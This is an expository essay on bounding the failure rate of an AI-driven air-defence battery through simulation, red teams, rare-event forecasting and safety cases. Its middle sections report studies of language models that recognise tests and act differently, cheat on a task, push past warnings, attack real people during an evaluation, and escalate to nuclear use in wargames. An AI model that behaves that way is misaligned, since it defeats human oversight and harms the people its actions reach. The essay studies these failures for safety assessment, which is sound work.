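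Road traffic shows how large the resulting error can be. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how far vehicles' acceleration strayed from a model's predictions, using data from the United States, Europe and China. Bell curves underestimated the frequency of deviations beyond five standard deviations by a factor of more than 10,000 on average. When the researchers simulated human drivers with a bell curve, they saw no crashes in 35.3 million miles, compared with about 70 expected at the real rate of about two per million miles. A curve with a heavier tail, which makes extreme deviations more common, gave 3.1 crashes per million miles, close enough to the real rate for chance to explain the difference.

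In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, a follow-up to Feng and colleagues' work, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge that simulated traffic can look realistic and still produce the wrong number of crashes. Their simulated drivers make errors, such as overlooking a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjust how often each kind of error occurs until the simulated crashes match real crash statistics. This is a sensible correction for road traffic, which provides many crashes to learn from, but the battery's engineers have no comparable statistics for the coming campaign.

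Engineers can calculate how high the failure rate might be if the simulation is somewhat wrong. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (2026) shows how to find the highest failure probability among all distributions within a chosen distance of the simulated one. For the kinds of failure it covers, this is equivalent to keeping the original distribution and counting near-failures as failures. In the worked example, lowering the failure threshold from 4.5 to about 4.1 would raise the estimate from 3.4 to 21.5 in a million. Engineers would still have to decide how wrong the simulation might be, and they would have little data to guide them on an enemy's jamming.

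### Checking a simulator against live trials

Engineers validate a simulator by running the same scenarios live and in simulation, then comparing the results. A simulator can miss failures that happen in reality, which gives false confidence, or produce failures that don't, which causes false alarms. For a weapon, false confidence is usually more dangerous.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, divide the difference between a live and a simulated estimate into three parts: random error in the live sample, random error in the simulated sample, and the simulator's bias. More tests reduce the first two, but only a better simulator reduces the bias.

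In their invented example, a driverless car has 17 near misses in 500 drives on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated drives (2.25%). The engineers want 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated drives raises this to 91%. After the engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 drives (2.9%), which meets the 95% requirement.

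The engineers then run 50,000 more simulated drives and obtain a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 3.0% for the near-miss rate in the simulator. The rate on the road is still much less certain, because they checked the simulator's agreement with the road only to within two percentage points, using 500 live drives.

The check becomes much weaker when failures are rare. Suppose the test team replays all 3,000 of the battery's live test tracks in the simulator, and the battery holds fire every time, as it did live. The agreement is perfect, but it is compatible with a simulator that can't reproduce any failures at all. We can put a number on this, because

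live failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of live failures that the simulator misses

By the rule of three, the last term could be as high as one in 1,000. Even if the simulated failure rate were one in a billion, the bound on the live rate would be about one in 1,000, the same as from the live tests alone. For the 30 jammed tracks, the bound would be 9.5%.

Besides the final decision, the engineers could compare the radar's position error and the software's hostility score for each track in the live test and in the simulation. If the errors and scores agree closely, and the simulator is based on well-understood physics, the engineers have some reason to trust its predictions beyond the conditions they have tested. But this trust depends partly on their judgement that the same physics and distributions still apply in untested conditions.

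Paired trials also let engineers correct estimates from an imperfect simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) do this in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* by taking the average result of many simulated trials and adding the average difference between live and simulated results in a smaller set of pairs. In tests of robots that handle objects, this reduced the number of live trials needed by 20–25%. They also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

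*Sim2Val* (2025) reports a larger reduction in the number of real samples needed, this time for driverless cars. Its researchers paired real drives with simulations to estimate a measure of how close the car came to other objects at intersections. With 138 real samples, they matched the precision of 807 samples without simulation. The reduction was so large because the real and simulated distances were very closely correlated, and every drive supplied a distance to compare. If the outcome of interest is a failure and none of the pairs contains one, the correlation cannot be estimated.

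Research on driverless cars has focused more on making simulations realistic than on checking whether they predict safety. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Nearly all included some validation or measurement, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. A more realistic image may not change what a car does, while a small timing error can turn a near miss into a crash. The review recommends that researchers report how often simulated and physical tests give different pass-or-fail results, with separate figures for false confidence and false alarms.

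They also caution that agreement between different simulators does not show that either matches reality. Two simulators of the battery could agree because both use the same intelligence estimate of an enemy jammer.

Validation is weakest for wartime conditions because engineers have no live data to compare the simulator with. They can check the radar model against aircraft on a range and the model of a known jammer against a copy of it, but they can't check a model of a jammer the enemy has kept secret, or of how enemy commanders will react once the battery starts shooting down their missiles. A simulator that has passed every available check may therefore model the physics accurately and the enemy wrongly. This is true of even the best military simulators, including the Joint Simulation Environment.

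*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), on US defence testing, recommends combining evidence from models and tests that vary in realism throughout a system's development. This should help engineers find disagreements between the results earlier, but only for conditions they can reproduce in at least one realistic test.

### What a red team's clean result is worth

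Dividing a red team's successes by its attempts can give the failure rate under one attack, but not in a campaign, because the attempts are not a random sample of what the battery will meet. If the team sends false identification replies on 40 tracks and the battery wrongly fires on 12, the failure rate under that attack is about 30%. To turn this into a rate for the campaign, the engineers would need to know how often and how well the enemy will carry out the attack.

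If the team finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how likely the team was to find a weakness if there was one. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% belief that the battery has a serious weakness. Bayes' theorem gives the belief that should remain after a clean result:

| Chance that the team would find an existing weakness | Remaining chance that there is one |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 44% |
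| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |

Assessors could estimate the chance in the left column by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the software and counting how many the team finds. The estimate will be too optimistic if the planted weaknesses are easier to find than the real ones. This is quite likely, because people can only plant kinds of weakness they have already thought of.

More attempts help if each has a real chance of exposing a weakness. Zhao and colleagues give the same formula for a directed search as for a run of clean tests. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of exposing a weakness, 300 attempts would miss it only 5% of the time. If the same weakness affects one ordinary track in 10,000, 300 randomly chosen tracks would miss it 97% of the time. A good red team can therefore find weaknesses far more efficiently than ordinary testing.

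But the chance per attempt is zero for any weakness the team's methods can't reach, so more attempts don't help. A team that varies only the strength of the jamming will never discover that the battery mishandles two aircraft that send the same identification code. A second team therefore adds most when it uses different methods. If two teams each have an independent 80% chance of finding a weakness, clean results from both reduce the 50% belief to about 4%. If the second team repeats the first team's attacks, the belief stays close to 17%.

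The experiments with Go programs showed that a system that beats every known attacker can still lose to a new one. A red team's report is therefore much more useful if it includes how long the team worked, what it tried and how much access it had to the software. A month of attacks without access to the software is weak evidence of how the system would perform against an enemy who has captured a battery and can study it for a year.

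## Do AI models behave in a test as they would in use?

Simulations and red teams can predict a system's behaviour only if the software responds to the same input in the same way in a test as in use. This is usually a fair assumption for conventional programs, but it is less safe for large AI models because some of them can detect that they are probably being tested.

Suppose the invented battery is upgraded so that a neural network scores each track and a language model, which also reads radio traffic and intelligence reports, makes the final classification.

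### Software without written rules

In conventional software, programmers write the rules, and other engineers can compare those rules with the specification. A neural network gets its behaviour from training, in which a program adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The battery's developers can still specify the outcome they want, such as never classifying an airliner as hostile. But they can't write down what an airliner looks like on radar in every condition, which is largely why they need the network. A mathematical proof can sometimes show that small changes to one recorded track will not change its classification, but not that the network will correctly classify a track unlike any in the records.

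Networks also learn shortcuts that work only on data like their training data. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. It scored 0.93 on new scans from those two and 0.82 on scans from a third, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Networks in the same study could identify a scan's hospital system almost perfectly, so they could use the source as a clue to the diagnosis. The battery's network might similarly learn some quirk of the test range's radar background. Its performance could then drop sharply on the first day somewhere else, without any gradual decline during testing.

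### Why recognising a test breaks the statistics

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of machines that behaved differently in tests. In 2015, American regulators announced that the cars' software detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

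Volkswagen's engineers wrote that rule on purpose. A language model can acquire a similar dependence from its training without anyone intending it. Suppose the battery's model fails at rate *p*₁ on tracks it treats as tests and at rate *p*₂ on tracks it treats as real. If it treats a share *r* of the test tracks as tests, the measured failure rate is

*r* *p*₁ + (1 − *r*) *p*₂

In a campaign where the model treats every track as real, the failure rate is simply *p*₂. If *p*₁ is zero, only the fraction 1 − *r* of the test tracks can reveal anything about *p*₂, so the upper bound from a clean run rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*). For the battery's 3,000 clean tracks and its campaign of 10,000:

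| Share of test tracks the model treats as tests | Tracks that are informative about real use | Unintended engagements at the upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3,000 | 10 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 20 |
| 90% | 300 | 100 |
| 100% | 0 | No limit below 10,000 |

The same arithmetic applies as for the 30 jammed tracks, but it is harder to use here because the test team may not know which tracks the model believed were tests, whereas it knew which tracks it had jammed.

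### How well models recognise tests

In 2025 Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to tell them apart. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that the models scored up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of a model working as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps. A score of 0.83 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test transcript as more test-like 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

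These scores depend partly on the questions researchers ask. *EvalDetectBench* found that one set of questions does not suit every model, and that results vary with the model that produced the transcripts. It also distinguishes the ability to recognise a test, which Needham and colleagues measured, from the tendency to think unprompted about being tested and act on it.

Larger models appear to be better at recognizing when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability grew with model size along a power law in publicly downloadable models. Researchers can look for this recognition inside a model by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on its internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined, with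 scores above 0.7. A model's internal activity can therefore contain information about whether it is being tested, even if its output never mentions this.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, checked whether four models would sabotage safety research. In simulated scenarios, the models worked as research assistants in an AI company. AISI found that every newer model it tested could reliably distinguish these scenarios from real deployment data when prompted, and called this an important limitation.

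AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

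If the battery's model treated 96% of its test tracks as tests and never failed on those, only 120 of the 3,000 tracks would show how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound would rise from 10 unintended engagements to about 250. But this calculation assumes much more than AISI found. A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and even if it does conclude this, it may still behave as it would in real use.

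Anthropic's own measurements come closer to capturing how models behave. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of its transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether the awareness made the model's conduct better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because an assessor would need both the direction and the size of the effect to correct a failure rate.

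### What recognition does to conduct

The most direct experiment is to tell a model that it is in a test and see what changes. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this at OpenAI, in long tasks where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

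They also compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models they studied did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a system look less safe than it is. For example, an agent that thinks it is being tested for persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

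A small experiment on a newer Anthropic model points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they often cheated, then added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Testing Fable 5.2 only with that line included would have underestimated its rate of cheating on the task about fivefold.

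peralice calls the work very tentative, and the chart covers one added line in one task. It may also fit OpenAI's result better than it first appears to. The added line mentioned what the benchmark measured as well as the fact that it was a benchmark, so Fable 5.2 may have been responding to the objective. Even so, the contrast between two successive versions means that a correction worked out for one model may not apply to the next.

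Models also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

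An automated battery that mistook a real attack for an exercise could be as dangerous as one that behaved well only in exercises. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good conduct deserves less weight if the model may have recognised the test, because it could have behaved well for that reason.

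OpenAI could measure the gap between tests and use because its models already had users. Before a war, the battery's makers have no record of real use to compare with their tests. They could replay recordings of peacetime traffic, which would at least look authentic to the model, but those recordings would include no enemy activity.

### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in simulations where the same model ran all eight nations for 14 simulated days. Each simulation began from a neutral scenario, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models, which are now far out of date, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

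*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, though newer ones have since replaced these too. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed power in six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The two leaders acted at the same time. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

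Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself. This is how many times each reached a given level:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. In GPT-5.2's two cases, the model chose a severe but lesser action, and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

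GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. It used tactical nuclear weapons on only one of the six sides it played in games with no stated deadline, but on all eight sides it played in games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different stories, so they may not be the only cause. For a tester, the size of the change matters more than its cause. A tester who had tried only open-ended scenarios would have thought GPT-5.2 cautious, perhaps too cautious, since it lost every one of those games against the other models.

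These counts can't serve as failure rates for a real crisis. Payne designed the scenarios to be tense, and they are not a sample of the crises a government will face. The numbers are also small. If the 14 sides Claude played were independent, its record of no all-out war would still be compatible with a rate of 19%.

A more basic objection is that models may behave differently in a game than in a real crisis. Nobody dies in a game, every game in the tournament produced a winner, and a model playing a fictional leader may write what such a leader would do in a novel. The model may also recognise that it is in a game. Comparing models with people who play the same game partly answers this objection, because the people also know that nobody will die. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The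 models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

The objection also applies to reassuring results. If a model had made peace in all 21 games, a government would have had little reason to expect it to do the same in a real crisis. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. He has published the code and full results so that others can repeat the games with newer models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which cites this work, adds scenarios on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

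### Estimating outputs too rare to see

A language model's output is usually partly random, so a prompt that has produced a thousand safe answers can still produce a dangerous one. Two groups have tried to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in ordinary tests.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a US non-profit, tested methods for estimating how often a model would produce a particular word fragment as its top choice. They used very small language models, of one to four layers, and eight precisely defined sources of random input. The fragments had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton found the true values by running about four billion inputs, but limited each method to the computing needed to run about 65,000. A random sample of that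 size would have less than a 1% chance of including an output with a probability of one in 10 million.

In one comparison, two approaches to estimating how often a model produces a rare output did better than plain sampling. Importance sampling, applied to the model's inputs, did best. The other approach recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fitted a simple distribution to it and calculated how often that distribution would produce the rare output. This second approach is still attractive for safety work because it does not require anyone to find an input that causes the failure.

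In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, worked with full-sized models and gave each prompt its own failure probability. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can multiply the probabilities of the words in a dangerous answer to find how likely the model was to give it. Tests without a single failure can therefore still show how close the model came to failing.

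The next step borrows from extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Let *P*(*n*) be the failure probability of the worst prompt among *n*. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*,

−ln *P*(*n*) ≈ *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

The constants *c* and *k* come from the highest failure probabilities in the test. Equivalently, −ln(−ln *P*) plotted against ln *n* is close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to larger numbers of prompts.

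Suppose the battery's makers apply this to their language model, with each non-hostile track as a prompt. The worst track in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a hostile classification, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. This gives *c* ≈ 31 and *k* ≈ 0.18, and the forecast continues as follows:

| Number of tracks | Chance that the model calls the worst one hostile |
| --- | --- |
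| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on behaviour such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals, and extrapolated to as many as 1,000 times more prompts than they had used for the fit. Most of their forecasts of the worst prompt's risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for a company that has tested thousands of prompts and expects millions of similar ones. For the battery, a factor of ten could separate an acceptable risk from an unacceptable one.

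Both methods also work only if future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, and an enemy can choose different ones. In the table, only about one track in a million has as much as a one-in-15 chance of being misclassified. An enemy who discovered what caused that risk, and could reproduce it on half of the campaign's 10,000 non-hostile tracks, could cause about 330 unintended engagements. The attacks on Go programs worked this way. Evaluation awareness adds another source of error, because the forecast extrapolates from the model's behaviour on the test prompts, including any caution it showed only because it recognised a test.

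## Can a safety argument justify a number that testing cannot reach?

The battery's 3,000 clean tracks cannot support a claim of a failure rate much below one in 1,000. Yet the designers of airliners and nuclear weapons claim rates of one in a million or one in a billion, which nobody has tested directly. They test the parts, work out which parts would have to fail together to cause an accident, and calculate the accident rate from that. A safety case is a written argument of this kind, together with its evidence.

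### Fault trees and barriers

A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to its causes. If any one of several causes would be enough, engineers add their probabilities. If all of them have to happen together and they are independent, engineers multiply the probabilities.

Suppose the battery's makers add a second safeguard, a separate computer that compares each track with civil flight plans and friendly missions and blocks the missile if it finds a match. The battery fires on a non-hostile aircraft only if the classifier is wrong and the computer fails to block the missile. If each safeguard independently fails on one track in 1,000, both fail on one in a million. As with separately written programs, the makers can test each safeguard on its own far faster than the two together.

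But some aircraft could defeat both safeguards. A damaged friendly fighter that has lost its transponder and left its planned route looks hostile to the classifier and matches no flight plan. Suppose one non-hostile track in 10,000 is like this:

| Safeguards, each failing on one track in 1,000 | Unintended engagements in the campaign, if failures are independent | With the shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
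| One | 10 | 10 |
| Two | 0.01 | 1 |
| Three | 0.00001 | 1 |

The shared cause makes the two safeguards about 100 times as likely to fail together as multiplying their separate failure probabilities would suggest. A third safeguard doesn't help unless it can cope with the damaged fighter.

Engineers therefore look for shared causes of failure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, recommends studying equipment installed close together, outside events such as fires and bird strikes, and mistakes in design or maintenance that could affect several systems. This works well for wires and pipes, which engineers can trace, but less well against an enemy looking for a shared weakness.

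A mathematical proof can sometimes remove a branch of the tree. The makers might prove that the software never sends a firing command while the block is active, which gives that failure a probability of zero if the proof's assumptions hold. Those assumptions can be wrong in small ways. A standard search program in Java contained a bug for nine years, although a well-known textbook contained a proof of the same method. The proof was valid only if whole numbers had no size limit, but in very long lists the sum of two positions became too large for the computer to store.

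### Nuclear weapons: one in a million, given an accident

Early US nuclear bombs kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use. In the late 1950s designers began to seal it inside, so safety came to depend on switches. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, reports that the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms in one bomb, and that a single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion.

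At the time, agencies could not even agree on what their safety figures meant. Some figures were for one weapon and others for the whole stockpile, and some assumed that an accident had already happened while others included the chance of one. In 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation before the weapon receives its pre-arm signal:

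- In normal storage and operation, it must not exceed one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or crash, it must not exceed one in a million per weapon per accident.

Accident records could never confirm these figures. By the rule of three, 100 accidents without a detonation would give an upper bound of 3% per accident, 30,000 times the limit. Sandia's safety engineers reached a similar conclusion and began burning and crushing components to see what happened. They found that circuit boards could melt and form new connections, and that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch.

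They responded with a design that requires much less knowledge of the accident:

1. A barrier surrounds the parts needed for detonation and keeps out stray electricity.
2. A switch called a strong link lets the arming signal through the barrier only after it receives a complex pattern that a fire or crash is extremely unlikely to produce. The weapon does not store the pattern, and a wrong one locks the switch.
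3. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, designed to fail early. In a fire, it melts well before the barrier or the strong link gives way.

The engineers mainly have to show that the weak link fails before the strong link, which they can test in a furnace, so they don't have to predict every fire. The argument could still fail in a fire that heated the strong link but not the weak link.

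Weaver explains that if two safety subsystems each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. With three, the chance that all fail is one in a billion. This holds only if the subsystems fail independently, which becomes harder to achieve as a design becomes more complex.

The argument also applies only to weapons that have the design. In 1990 Congress asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to review warhead safety. Weaver, citing their report, writes that only half of the stockpile had the new safety design more than twenty years after engineers first recommended it. The panel also concluded that experts had underestimated the risk of accidental nuclear detonation for some warheads. Newer three-dimensional computer models had shown that the older two-dimensional ones could be misleading.

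In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, a reply to a congressional request from the same year, Kidder called the weapons' nuclear safety record perfect. This doesn't contradict the panel, because a few dozen accidents would probably produce no detonation even if each had a one in 1,000 chance of causing one.

Walske's criteria cover accidents but not adversaries. They apply to component malfunctions "in the absence of any input except for specified signals", so they exclude a saboteur who has the correct signal. A saboteur, unlike a fire, also searches for the weakest point in a barrier. The criteria also exclude a deliberate launch in response to a false alarm.

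A strong link could also stop the battery from firing in storage or during transport. But unlike a nuclear weapon, the battery uses its own software to decide when to fire. Once the crew switches the battery on, a mistaken classification produces the same signal that the strong link requires to allow firing.

### Aviation: one in a billion per hour

Civil aviation's limit on catastrophic failures came from dividing up a total. FAA guidance traces it to British officials who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s:

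1. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. They attributed roughly 10% of these to the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of one in 10 million for all system failures together.
3. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally, which gave one in a billion each.

The FAA does not accept the number on its own. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and a favourable calculation is not enough if experience shows that such a failure can happen. The FAA has kept the figures since Concorde because it considers the resulting aircraft acceptably safe in service. Airliners fly many millions of hours in ordinary conditions, so regulators can check the method's results in a way that the battery's owners cannot.

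Human error is a weak point in these calculations. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If the crew can recognise a failure and the response doesn't overload them, the manufacturer may assume that they respond correctly, which means the fault tree gives this human safeguard a zero probability of failure.

This assumption proved disastrous in the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was at too steep an angle to the air. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise a familiar fault and correct it immediately, so it rated this failure "major" instead of catastrophic. Under the FAA's scale, a major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. The rating also meant that Boeing did not have to connect MCAS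 to a second sensor.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, reports that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement MCAS would cause but not the sensor failure that could trigger it. In the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's controls shake, which warns of a stall, and produced conflicting speed and altitude readings. The pilots had to work out which procedure mattered most while dealing with these warnings.

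Boeing had evidence that the assumption was doubtful. FAA guidance allowed pilots about four seconds to react. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. In 2016, Boeing raised the maximum movement MCAS could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, repeated the simulator assessment, and kept the "major" rating.

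Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely. Of the three crews in the investigation, two lost control.

After the first crash, an FAA analysis assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. Even so, it predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. If the one-in-100 figure were right, the chance that at least two of three crews would fail would be about one in 3,400. Three flights are too few for a good estimate, and investigators examined them because of the crashes, but they are still strong evidence that the assumption was too optimistic.

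The overall crash rate was also far above one in a billion. The fleet had grown to 387 aircraft by the second crash. Even if all of them had flown ten hours a day since the model entered service in May 2017, two crashes would mean a rate nearly 800 times that limit. Boeing had never claimed a rate of one in a billion for this fault, because its assumption about pilots had put the fault in a less strict category.

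The battery's makers could make the same mistake if they counted the operator as a third safeguard. They would need to test whether the operator notices a wrong classification while dealing with jamming, alarms and many other tracks.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general reason to doubt very small calculated probabilities. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

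P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term, the probability that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs, is then one in a million. This makes the total about 1,000 times the report's figure of one in a billion. Lowering that figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

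An argument can fail through its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the reliability of each separately. The older warhead estimates and Boeing's assumption about pilots both contained model errors. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw may even be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a sample from two leading journals in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors. But neither figure measures how often a safety case is badly wrong, because the retraction estimate comes from biomedical research and many of the statistical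 errors were slips in rounding or copying.

Under the two-safeguard argument, the battery's expected number of unintended engagements in the campaign is 0.01. Suppose the argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, in which case the battery fails at the upper bound from its tests and makes 10 unintended engagements. The expected number then rises about fiftyfold, to about 0.5. If the enemy jams half of the tracks, the bound is 475 and the expected number is about 24. Direct tests are therefore still valuable when there is a good safety argument, because they bound how often the system could fail if the argument is wrong.

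The main objection is that nobody knows P(not A), the chance that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values are unlikely to be available, and consider P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, even harder to estimate. If P(not A) could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100, and P(X|not A) anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 10, the overall chance of catastrophe ranges from about one in 500 million to one in 1,000.

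They reply that even crude estimates can change how people see a risk. In a different debate, about the risks of AI, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the related point that people who have to choose cannot avoid rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. In practice, the formula is more useful for exposing an overconfident estimate than for producing a new one. Anyone who claims a risk of one in a billion has to explain why the chance of a harmful mistake in the argument is even smaller.

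*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to courts judging the safety of physics experiments. It mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With a number that small, almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

When a report's risk figure is already close to zero, the true risk is probably higher if the argument behind the figure is flawed, because almost any other value is higher. A second, independent argument can reduce this danger.

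### Safety cases for frontier AI

Safety cases for the most capable AI models often end in a yes-or-no claim, such as that releasing a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and Krook, 2025) studies how much confidence to place in such a claim, which is close to estimating P(A). It examines an inability argument, which is an argument that a model is not capable enough to cause a particular harm, in this case by helping with cyberattacks.

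They found it "challenging" to express confidence as a number, although trying to do so could improve the safety case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they used language models in place of a panel of experts who give estimates and revise them over several rounds. This may make the process more transparent, but models with similar training could agree on the same mistake.

Anthropic has used verbal grades in its risk reports. Its 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its models rated the risk as very low but not completely negligible, and its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 gave a similar rating. AI developers have good reasons not to give a precise figure, since they have no long record of comparable systems and no set of parts with known failure rates to multiply. Their safeguards may also fail together, for example if a model recognises when it is being tested.

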